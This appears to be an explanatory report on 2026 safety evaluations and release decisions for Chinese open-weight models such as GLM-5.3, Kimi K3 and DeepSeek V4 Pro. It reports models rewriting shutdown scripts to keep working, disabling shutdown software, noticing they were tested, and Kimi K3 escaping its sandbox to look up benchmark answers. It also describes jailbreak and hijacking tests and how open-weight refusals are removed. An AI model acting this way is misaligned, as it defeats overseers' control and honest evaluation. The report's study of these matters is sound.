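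### The American test of GLM-5.2

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on June 16, 2026. It reported the model's coding scores but no results on hacking, safeguards, or resistance to hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The US government's testing center, CAISI, covered all three about three weeks later in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

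CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. It asked GLM-5.2 and several other models a private set of sensitive biology questions, and measured how often each one complied and how much relevant detail it gave. GLM-5.2 refused more of these questions than the other Chinese models but far fewer than the American ones, and its answers contained more detail than the American models' answers. CAISI didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the test measures how willing a model is to help but gives little evidence of how useful its help would be.

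CAISI also sent the models 30 hacking requests with a clearly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added a publicly known jailbreak. But it refused none of ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a known flaw in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. Security researchers do similar work to protect software, so a developer can't just block all of it. Still, CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards don't fully prevent people from using the model for attacks.

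GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the full set of 41 browser flaws in the ExploitBench benchmark, compared with 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Zhipu had therefore put weaker safeguards on a less dangerous model, which is somewhat reassuring while the gap lasts.

GLM-5.2's best results were in resisting hijacking. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks through emails, calendar entries and documents, and none of them worked. When it used an automated system to design new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed models. This kind of resistance protects an agent's user from outside attackers, but it doesn't protect anyone from a user who wants to cause harm. Business customers also want it, so Zhipu would have had a reason to provide it even without norms about severe risks.

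### Why a safeguard protects less in an open-weight model

The gap in refusals between GLM-5.2 and the American models may come partly from filters outside the models. CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, including any separate filters their developers had added. It tested the Chinese models without such filters, because someone who downloads the weights wouldn't have them. Zhipu's own service might block more questions than CAISI's copy of GLM-5.2 did.

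The developer of a hosted model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and also run separate software that screens questions and answers or looks for suspicious behavior across many conversations. That software stays on the developer's servers, so people who download the model get only the trained refusals. They can then remove those refusals, making as many attempts as they like without anyone noticing.

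CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse an open-weight model, because it tested only what people can get by writing prompts, not copies retrained to stop refusing. A 90% refusal rate might mean a lot for a hosted chatbot, where the developer can investigate the 10% of requests that get through, but for a model on an attacker's own server it mainly measures how much work the attacker has to do before misusing it.

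Safeguards on hosted models also fail. The British government's AI Security Institute has found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, although the strongest safeguards took far more effort to break.

The difference between hosted and open-weight models is smaller for the largest ones. ASPI's *AI Under Heaven—01* points out that Moonshot's Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is far too large for a personal computer, so most people have to use it through Moonshot or another hosting company. A hosting company can add its own filters, but it may choose not to, and a well-funded attacker can rent servers and run the weights privately.

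### Kimi K2.5 and Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 without a safety evaluation. It made the weights public under a modified version of the permissive MIT license, according to the European Open Source AI Index. Independent researchers published an evaluation only after people could download the model.

For Kimi K3, by contrast, outside test results came out before the planned release of the weights. Moonshot put the model online on July 16, 2026, and planned to release the weights by July 27. On July 23, the British and American testing centers, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). That left Moonshot four days to read the assessment and reconsider the release. The two centers tested only hacking, and the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests they could run.

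Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, slightly higher than in CAISI's earlier run. None of Kimi K3's attacks let it run arbitrary code on the target, the most serious outcome the benchmark measures. The most capable models achieved this for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The centers also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven.

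AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The simulated network in the test had no defenders and a planted route for the attacker, so it was easier to attack than most real targets.

The practical gap is probably smaller than these numbers indicate. The centers tested the American models with their filters off to measure full ability, but ordinary users can't turn those filters off. Anyone with Kimi K3's weights could use all the ability the testers measured in it.

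ASPI reports that AISI had also tested an earlier version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro that month and found that its refusals of hacking tasks were easy to overcome.

### CAICT's tests

CAICT, the industry ministry's testing body, launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024 and runs it with the AIIA, which helps bring in companies. In the benchmark's best-known result, from July 2025, CAICT graded 15 models from Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek and rated two of the models high risk. All 15 were open-source models for writing code, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China. The grades therefore cover only a small part of what Western frameworks mean by severe risk.

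CAICT tested the models for malfunctions, such as faulty code, and misuse, such as writing malware. Non-experts who asked for attack code got working code in 32.7% of attempts, and 9.5% of the outputs could have done real harm without changes. The models rejected fewer than 40% of the more advanced attempts to trick them. When CAICT asked them to rewrite existing code for a malicious purpose, they resisted 53.7% of the time.

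CAICT, a Chinese state body, published these poor results about Chinese companies. But it didn't include any Western models in that round, so we can't tell from the figures whether American coding models would have done better.

CAICT says that foreign tests concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests focus more on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values. In one project of the latter kind, CAICT and Ant Group examined the reasoning that DeepSeek's R1 writes out before answering, found that 6% of it touched on sensitive categories, and called this a "new type of content security risk", according to ChinAI.

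For 2026, CAICT invited companies to register for tests in June and July, and said it would then issue certificates and publish results. The certificate gives companies a reason to take part, but a company that expects a bad grade can choose not to. Zhang Linghan, a Chinese scholar of AI governance, has said that China's rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

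### Concordia AI's risk monitor

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform compares Chinese and Western models. It covers 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* summarizes the platform's first report, on the third quarter of 2025. In that report, the risk scores of the GPT and Claude models stayed low, while those of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose and then fell. The models whose scores fell were still becoming more capable, so their developers had probably strengthened their safeguards.

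In May 2026, Concordia reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it announced that risk scores had risen severalfold and that, in the words of AI Safety in China, "multiple models" had crossed a "key threshold".

Concordia's platform tracks developers worldwide, so the August finding isn't specific to China. Concordia launched a second version of the platform on July 19, and new methods may explain part of the increase. Nothing happens automatically when a model crosses one of the platform's thresholds. Its developer would have to decide to act on the warning.

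### DeepSeek commissions a test of V4 Pro

The most detailed outside test of a Chinese model is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which DeepSeek paid for. It covers the version of DeepSeek's flagship open-weight model, V4 Pro, that the company released on August 13, 2026. Concordia published its findings in late November.

Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results. It says that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and that the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did not respond to the South China Morning Post's request for comment, so this account of the terms comes only from Concordia.

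These are good terms because DeepSeek couldn't suppress a bad result or pay more for a good one. Concordia still had some incentive to be lenient, since it also advises organizations on AI safety and may want more work from AI companies. It had also recently written guidance on open-weight models with staff from Zhipu, whose GLM-5.3 was one of the models it compared with DeepSeek's. But the report contains enough embarrassing results to suggest that Concordia didn't go easy on its client.

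The 84-page report covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 how it tends to behave, and seven how well its safeguards withstand attacks. Concordia compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Risk area | What Concordia found in V4 Pro 0813 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | It helps users find and exploit flaws, but can't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself |
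| Biology | It beats human baselines on some tests and may make it easier to troubleshoot lab work or interpret DNA and protein sequences |
| Chemistry | It knows a lot of chemistry, but trails the best models on hard reasoning and hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's; it avoids harmful persuasion more often than before, but less often than the other models |
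| Loss of control | It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly for long, but it sometimes prevents its own shutdown |

V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best closed model and the best open-weight model in all five areas. The biology result doesn't establish that V4 Pro could help with every stage of making a weapon. Concordia was more worried about the model's safeguards than its abilities, and warned that a less capable model is not necessarily safer to deploy.

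### Shutdown and jailbreaks

In the shutdown test, the model worked in an environment containing a script that would switch it off when it finished its task. It rewrote such scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without extra guardrails, and in 12% with them. *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which the model changed the script to print "shutdown suppressed" and carried on working.

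A month earlier, Fangcun AI, a Beijing organization whose core members come from Tsinghua University, found similar behavior in another DeepSeek model, V4.1 Flash. It ran 34 evaluations without funding or special access from DeepSeek. The model disabled shutdown software in 39% of tests after a warning that shutdown was imminent, but in only 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). The drop suggests that the model was mostly trying to finish its work and would usually obey a clear instruction to allow shutdown, but an operator may not think to give one.

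Both groups warn that the models often seemed to recognize they were being tested. Concordia saw signs of this in 80% of the unguarded shutdown runs. A model might resist more often if it treats the situation as a puzzle, or less often if it expects someone to grade its behavior, so the real rate could be higher or lower than 40%. Concordia treats the result as an early warning and advises against reading it as evidence of intent.

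When Concordia adapted its jailbreak attacks to the model's responses, safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points on a 100-point scale. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The American research group FAR.AI had already called V4 Pro's built-in safeguards brittle.

With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models. A company can therefore offer a reasonably safe product by using a protected service, but it would have to add its own protection if it ran the weights alone.

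Even the unguarded results probably understate the risk from a downloaded copy. Concordia tested the model through an interface, without looking inside it or changing its weights, so it couldn't test a copy retrained to stop refusing, a test its own guidance asks developers to run.

### The timing and the words "systemic risk"

Concordia's report came out about 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model, too late to affect the decision to publish the weights. It could still inform customers and influence DeepSeek's next model.

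"Systemic risk" is the EU AI Act's term for severe, large-scale risks from the most capable general-purpose models. Concordia's five risk areas closely follow the EU code of practice, including the phrase "harmful manipulation", but leave out radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia also says the European AI Office chose it as one of 20 organizations for a 2026 workshop on the qualifications outsiders should need to evaluate models with systemic risk.

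The vocabulary is therefore European, and Concordia seems to want European regulators to recognize it as an evaluator. But the report isn't an official EU assessment. Concordia presents it as work that DeepSeek commissioned and mentions no legal requirement for it. DeepSeek hasn't explained its reasons, but it may have wanted to reassure European customers or prepare for regulators' questions.

### How close this comes to Western practice

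DeepSeek followed the Western norm of outside testing here. It never signed the Seoul commitments, and the Chinese commitments it did sign don't provide for outside tests, so it went further on outside testing than it had promised. It also let Concordia publish results on severe risks, which few Chinese companies had done by the middle of 2026.

In the strongest Western examples, developers give outside testers more access, and give it earlier. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, along with private information about how the companies used them. METR also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in Concordia's comparison, before OpenAI deployed it. Concordia, by contrast, used an interface to test a model that the public had been able to download since August.

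Even under these Western arrangements, a company can invite outside testers and still leave them unable to judge whether the company's own tests were any good.

Tencent's timing was closer to the Western practice. Stan reports that the safety firms Alice and Fangcun AI tested its Hy4 model before release. When Tencent (2026) announced the model on November 4, it said the weights and system cards, which describe a model's tests and limits, would follow within days. If either firm had found a serious problem, Tencent could still have delayed the launch or kept the weights private.

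## Release decisions in 2026

On August 14, 2026, Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A company gives something up when it delays a release, so a delay is better evidence that a safety norm affected a decision than a signature or a published document. Zhipu's delay is the best-known Chinese case, but Moonshot's decision in October to leave hacking material out of a model's training probably did more to reduce the risk.

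### How Zhipu released GLM-5.3

Zhipu built GLM-5.3 on the same base model as GLM-5.2. All the improvement came from post-training, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Zhipu wrote in its *GLM-5.3* model card (2026) that "cyber capability developed faster than we expected" during this stage.

The model's hacking ability was no accident, though. Zhipu had let it practice in controlled environments so that it would get better at finding flaws, as Axios reported. According to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the surprise was how much better it also became at turning a flaw into a working attack. Zhipu's own scores show the jump:

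| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (developing attacks on real flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym (attacks completed out of 869, six-hour limit) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 could find flaws about as well as the best American models then generally available, but it was clearly worse at exploiting them.

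Zhipu's announcement, which Interconnects quotes, described a staged release. Selected security partners would first evaluate the model "in controlled settings". More people would then get access, including through Zhipu's API, which lets other companies' software use the model. Zhipu would release the weights last, "once the necessary safety evaluations and release preparations are complete".

Paying customers could apparently use GLM-5.3 on Zhipu's servers from the start, while Zhipu held back the weights. Interconnects wrote on launch day that subscribers to Zhipu's coding plan could already use the model, and DeepLearning.AI lists those subscriptions at $18 to $168 a month. The first step was therefore less restrictive than the limited release to trusted partners that *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (WIRED, 2026) described, although those partners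 may have had a less guarded version.

### Testing and protections

Zhipu worked with researchers from Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with Chinese security companies, including Qi An Xin, Venustech, DarkNavy and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that their trials found 2,436 verified flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. Zhipu also opened a service that uses GLM-5.3 to scan code for flaws, so that software maintainers could use the model defensively.

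This work helps defenders, but it mainly measures how good the model is at finding bugs. Before publishing the weights, a developer also needs to know how easily a criminal could get the model to attack someone, including after retraining it to stop refusing. Zhipu had announced most of the flaws on launch day, so the trials that found them came before the two-week hold. The model card gives the hacking scores but no results from tests of the safeguards.

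Zhipu added three protections. It screened users' requests with a classifier, monitored the reasoning the model writes out as it works, and trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the downloaded weights. According to Axios, Zhipu acknowledged when it announced the model that it could not control how people modified or used it once the weights were public.

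Zhipu released the weights of GLM-5.3 on August 28, two weeks after announcing the model. Li Zixuan, who heads Z.ai at Zhipu, said the company had added two weeks of comprehensive safety evaluation because of the model's hacking abilities, according to IT Home's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026). In *GLM-5.3: offene Gewichte, 217 GB Minimum*, the German writer Patrick Cornelißen (2026) noted that outsiders can't judge what Zhipu achieved in that time. He found it more newsworthy that a company that usually releases quickly had postponed a release over hacking risks.

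A month later, Anthropic tested the safeguards and found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison favors Claude, since Anthropic competes with Zhipu and a model on its developer's servers can have protections that a downloaded one lacks. The figures for GLM-5.3 are still very poor for a model that had just gone through an extra safety evaluation. Zhipu either missed the weakness or knew about it and published the weights anyway.

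### The new license

Zhipu had released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT license, which lets people do almost anything with a model. The license for GLM-5.3 is similar, with one new condition. A company must pass a safety review by Zhipu before using the model commercially if it meets two tests:

- It sells access to models as a service, letting customers run or fine-tune them with real control over the inputs and settings.
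- Together with its affiliates, it has taken in more than $10 billion over 12 consecutive months.

Zhipu decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, according to Cornelißen.

The review could reduce misuse, because Zhipu could require a large cloud company to add filters and monitor for abuse before offering GLM-5.3 to its many customers. Few developers keep any control over how others host their models after publishing the weights.

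But the condition depends on a company's revenue, which has little to do with how dangerous its use of the model would be. The biggest cloud companies are probably the hosts most likely to have good security teams already. A small hosting company with no filters needs no review, and neither does someone running the model on private servers. Criminals will ignore the license. The clause is a real safety measure, but it also has an obvious commercial use, because Zhipu itself sells access to GLM-5.3 and the review gives it power over some of its largest potential competitors.

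### Could a bad result have stopped the release?

Zhipu reported high scores and postponed the release, but it did not say what score would have been too high. It had promised in Seoul to set thresholds but had not named any before it announced the delay.

Zhipu's announcement also made publication sound certain. It said the weights would be released once the evaluations were complete, but not that the model had to pass them. Zhipu had also announced the length of the delay in advance. It could have extended the delay after an alarming result, but it gave the public no way to tell what result would have led it to do so. Under the Shanghai framework, this would look like a yellow-zone decision, in which a developer stages the release, but Zhipu didn't say where the red zone begins.

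*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher as saying that, to the best of their knowledge, this was the first time a Chinese lab was "publicly justifying a delayed open release of model weights with safety considerations". The researcher also saw it as a sign that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks of open weights. Concordia later wrote guidance on open-weight models with Zhipu staff, so it isn't a fully independent observer, but the claim is narrow and plausible. Chinese companies had kept models closed before, but giving safety as the reason for a delay was new.

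Other companies have waited almost as long without giving a safety reason. Moonshot put Kimi K3 online in July and planned to publish its weights 11 days later. It announced its next major model in October and planned to publish those weights 12 days later. A two-week gap is not unusual, and it lets a company sell access before anyone else can host the model. The main evidence that safety caused Zhipu's delay is Li's statement that the company added the two weeks specifically for the evaluation.

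The GLM-5.3 release counts as acting, because Zhipu apparently changed its schedule and license in response to a danger that the Western norms address. The case is weak because Zhipu had set no limit beforehand, published no safety results afterward and gave up all control of the weights after 14 days.

### The comparison with Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview four months earlier, also because of concerns about hacking. Fasano and colleagues describe it as the first model that could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish by itself. AISI, the British testing institute, counts the advances that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made that April among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen.

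The two models were about equally dangerous by Anthropic's measure. GLM-5.3 built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?*. The companies therefore faced similar problems, and the differences in what they did are easy to compare:

| | Claude Mythos Preview | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It could build complete attacks by itself | Its hacking ability grew faster than Zhipu expected |
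| Stated reason for the limits | Such abilities would spread, and defenders needed a head start | Defenders and attackers could both use the model |
| First users | Selected organizations securing important software | Security partners, with Zhipu's coding subscribers apparently able to use it too |
| Length | About two months until a similar model with safeguards went on general sale | Two weeks until the weights were public |
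| End state | Weights stay private, and organizations must register for the models best at hacking | Anyone can download and alter the model |

Fasano and colleagues explain Anthropic's decision by citing a forecast that other models would soon have the same abilities. Anthropic doesn't attribute the decision to crossing a threshold set in advance. Anthropic had published a framework and Zhipu had not, but both companies seem to have looked at a surprisingly capable model and made a judgment. Anthropic's decision also departs noticeably from the norm as written.

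The partners in Project Glasswing, the program through which Anthropic shared Mythos Preview, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Zhipu's partners did similar work on a smaller scale, but had much less time, about two weeks, before the model became public. Security researchers commonly give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. Some urgent flaws can be fixed in two weeks, but millions of people will not have installed the fixes by then.

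Anthropic's and Zhipu's releases differed most after the restricted period. On June 9, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It kept a separate version, Mythos 5, for approved users. DeepLearning.AI contrasts these lasting limits with Zhipu's temporary ones. If Anthropic discovers a new kind of attack, it can still tighten its safeguards or close an account, while Zhipu can do so only for people who use its own service.

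The US government also restricted the American models, imposing export controls on June 12 that blocked foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). The original April decision about Mythos Preview is therefore a better comparison with Zhipu than anything that happened to Anthropic's models after mid-June.

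Interconnects estimates that Zhipu takes days to release a finished model, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. If that is right, taking two weeks was a big change for Zhipu, though it would be unremarkable at an American lab. Interconnects also argues that monitoring users "barely matters" when the weights will soon be public.

Blanco, citing Interconnects writer Nathan Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by October 6. That is mildly reassuring, but attackers rarely announce which model they used, and investigators may be unable to tell. It also doesn't show that the delay helped, because there might have been no such reports even if Zhipu had published the weights on August 14.

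### GLM-5.3-Flash

Zhipu released a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, without the same precautions. The model had already appeared anonymously as Ox Alpha on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, where it quickly became popular. Zhipu identified itself as the developer in late August and published the weights at the same time. Cornelißen dates their release to August 27, a day before the full model's weights were released.

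Flash has the ordinary MIT license, so even the largest cloud company can host it without a safety review. It has 320 billion parameters, compared with 753 billion for the full GLM-5.3, and is much easier to run. Even the most heavily compressed version of the full model needs 217 gigabytes of memory, which Cornelißen thinks restricts it mostly to hosting companies and firms with their own clusters. He considers Flash the more useful release for most teams. Being easier to run also makes Flash practical for criminal groups with limited money.

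Anthropic found that Flash, the smaller model, could assemble a reliable attack on Google's Chrome browser for $20.40 at Zhipu's prices, according to Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu* (2026). One successful attack doesn't establish that Flash matches the full model, but it undermines the idea that Flash was so much less dangerous that only the full model needed a delay.

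Zhipu may have tested Flash privately and decided that it was safe enough. Without details of any such tests, it is hard to explain on safety grounds why Zhipu treated Flash differently. The Flash release doesn't count as acting, and it weakens the case that Zhipu applied a consistent policy to the GLM-5.3 family.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot put Kimi K3 online on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Within a day, the model had replaced Claude Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Scientific American (2026) reported that demand was so high that Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions. Publishing the weights would let other companies serve some of the customers Moonshot couldn't.

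Moonshot offered hosted access first and the weights later, which looks like a staged release. It had given a date for the weights but doesn't appear to have justified the gap on safety grounds.

In the joint British and American test, published four days earlier, Kimi K3 was able to attack poorly defended networks but was far behind the best closed models. Moonshot had no published threshold that it could compare with these results to explain why the release should or shouldn't go ahead.

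Moonshot then published the weights. The mixed results from outside testers produced no visible change, but they were not so alarming that every careful developer would have withheld the weights, so the release doesn't prove that Moonshot would ignore a clear danger. Officials in Beijing didn't stop the release either, which Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* takes as a sign that they considered the risk acceptable.

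In August, Kimi K3 also drew scrutiny for escaping its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, during a test and looking up a benchmark's answers online. By then Moonshot could no longer withdraw the model. The release is therefore not an example of a developer acting on a safety norm, despite the gap before the weights came out.

### Moonshot removes hacking data

Moonshot took a different approach with its next major model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in late October. It removed cyber-related data from the model's training material and the environments where it practiced tasks, while trying to keep its general coding skills. The company said it aimed not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

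It measured the effect by training a similar version without the cuts and giving both versions its internal test of finding and exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports how they compared with two other open models:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
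| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced its improvement over Kimi K3 by only about a sixth. The score rose by almost 48 points, compared with about 57 without the cuts. Moonshot therefore still released a model that was far better at hacking than the one before it.

This was probably unavoidable to some extent. A model that is good at reading code, spotting mistakes and working through long tasks has many of the skills a hacker needs, even if it was never trained on attacks. Moonshot could have reduced the risk of misuse further only by making the model a worse programmer or keeping the weights private.

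The comparison with DeepSeek makes Moonshot's decision more impressive. The cuts lowered K3.1 Pro's score from above that of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which anyone could already download, to below it. If Moonshot wanted to avoid releasing the best freely available model for hacking, the cuts achieved that on this test. "Absolute frontier" could also include closed models. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is still behind the best of those, but the version without the cuts may have been too.

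Moonshot's aim works a little like a capability threshold, but the limit depends on other companies' models. If a competitor publishes a stronger model, Moonshot can publish one just as strong and still keep to its aim, even if both models are very dangerous. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology depends on what a model can help a person do, regardless of what else is available. Moonshot also expressed its policy as an aim and didn't say which test result would make it cancel a release.

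Removing training data suits open-weight models better than most of Zhipu's protections do. Someone who wants to add the missing knowledge has to find suitable data and train the model on it, which takes more skill and money than removing refusals. A determined government could do it, but many ordinary criminals probably wouldn't bother.

Moonshot's deliberate cuts also made its model worse at some work that customers might have paid for. Companies use the same skills to find flaws in their own software, and Moonshot itself argues that open models can help organizations secure old systems that get little attention. It announced the cuts when it introduced the model, about 12 days before the weights were due.

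This is the clearest case of acting among Chinese release decisions in 2026. Moonshot changed the model itself, and the change remains in downloaded copies. It also did some publishing, reporting at launch a test result for a severe risk and a comparison that showed how much its precaution had achieved. It had signed neither set of commitments. China had proposed export controls on AI hacking tools a week before the announcement, so government pressure may have contributed, although Moonshot must have prepared the training data well before then.

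### ByteDance's safety department

In August, ByteDance formed a department for AI data and safety at the same level as Seed, its AI research group, and Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026). A department this senior can matter a lot if its head has the power to delay a model over the objections of the people who built it.

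Most of the department's reported work concerns data, however. It finds and cleans training data, generates synthetic data, and sets quality standards. It grew out of a global data team that ByteDance set up in 2023. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok, a background closer to content moderation than to testing for biological weapons or loss of control. Concordia AI called the team a "new safety department" in the title of an October newsletter, which sounds more specialized than TechNode's description.

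The department may help ByteDance keep its promise to create a safety team, one of the Chinese commitments it signed through its cloud business. ByteDance could also use its control over training data to remove dangerous material, as Moonshot did. But the department would change a release decision only if ByteDance used it to delay, restrict or alter a model.

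## Why Chinese developers follow or ignore these norms

In late October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had cut hacking material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Less than two weeks later, Tencent announced Hy4. *Tencent launches Hy4 model to boost visual reasoning, AI safety* (Chang, 2026) reports that Tencent had also limited Hy4's cybersecurity training data, to make the model harder to misuse for cyberattacks or harmful biological research. Tencent had almost certainly finished most of Hy4's training before Moonshot's announcement, so it can't have got the idea from there.

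Two competitors therefore took the same precaution at about the same time, and neither had signed the Seoul commitments. They may have been imitating Western labs, responding to pressure from Beijing, protecting their business abroad, or reacting to what their own models could do. These explanations lead us to expect different things:

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|---|
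| Imitation of Western labs | Soon after a Western lab does the same | Repeats odd details of Western documents | Firms with Western ties, such as the Seoul signatories |
| Pressure from Beijing | Several firms at once, after an official signal | Official Chinese terms | Firms that officials have called in |
| Foreign customers and markets | Around foreign launches and legal deadlines | English, with terms that foreign buyers or regulators use | Firms that depend most on foreign sales |
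| More dangerous models | Just after a jump in the firm's own test results | Names the ability that jumped | Firms with the most capable models |

### Imitation of Western labs

The strongest evidence for imitation is in the text of Chinese safety documents. The Chinese commitments share language with the Seoul commitments, and the Shanghai framework openly builds on Anthropic's policy. But a ministry think tank and a state-backed laboratory wrote those documents. Until autumn 2026, the companies themselves had published so little about severe risks that there was little wording to compare.

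Tencent published an 81-page system card for Hy4. According to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), it was the first major Chinese AI company to publish independent evaluations of frontier risks in such a document. American labs had already made the system card a standard way to report on a new model. Tencent used the same name and format, so it probably borrowed the form from them, whatever its reason for publishing. It presented the card as part of its commitment to "responsible open-source AI development".

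Imitation explains release decisions less well. If Western ties mattered most, Zhipu and MiniMax, the only Seoul signatories among the seven main developers, should have led. Zhipu did delay a release over hacking risks, four months after Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview. But MiniMax did nothing comparable, and Moonshot, which had signed neither pledge, took the most effective step of the year. Moonshot also used a different method from Anthropic, changing what its model learned instead of limiting who could use it.

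Anthropic's retreat from its pause commitment in February 2026 is a rough test of this explanation. If Chinese companies simply followed Anthropic, they should have become less careful afterward, but several became more careful. This is weak evidence, because no Chinese company had published a pause commitment to drop. Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview two months later also gave them a stricter example, so they may have paid more attention to Anthropic's actions than to its written commitments.

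### Pressure from Beijing

In the early summer of 2026, China's Commerce Ministry met with leading AI companies to discuss limiting foreigners' access to the country's most advanced models. Three people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu were among the companies present (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The talks covered both closed and open models, including some unreleased ones. According to The Wire China, the options went as far as barring public release.

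Officials also raised the idea of making it a national security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and of restricting who could invest in AI startups. Both ideas aim to keep valuable technology in China rather than to prevent a catastrophe. In April, the state planning agency had ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a startup with Chinese founders.

Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, partly because Washington might use it against China. That fear would give the government reason both to want a Chinese equivalent and to control it. Zhou Hongyi, who founded the antivirus company 360, has said publicly that China needs to develop its own Mythos.

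#### Proposals for tiered rules

Chinese legal scholars have meanwhile proposed different rules for different kinds of open model. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a scheme that Chen Bing of Nankai University put forward in May, at a roundtable convened by a division of the Supreme People's Court. It has three tiers:

- **Basic technology:** developers file paperwork and release it.
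- **Strategic and frontier technology:** developers undergo a security assessment and face export controls.
- **Core technology bearing on national security:** developers in principle don't open it at all, or open it only within strict limits.

By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining this logic to ordinary readers.

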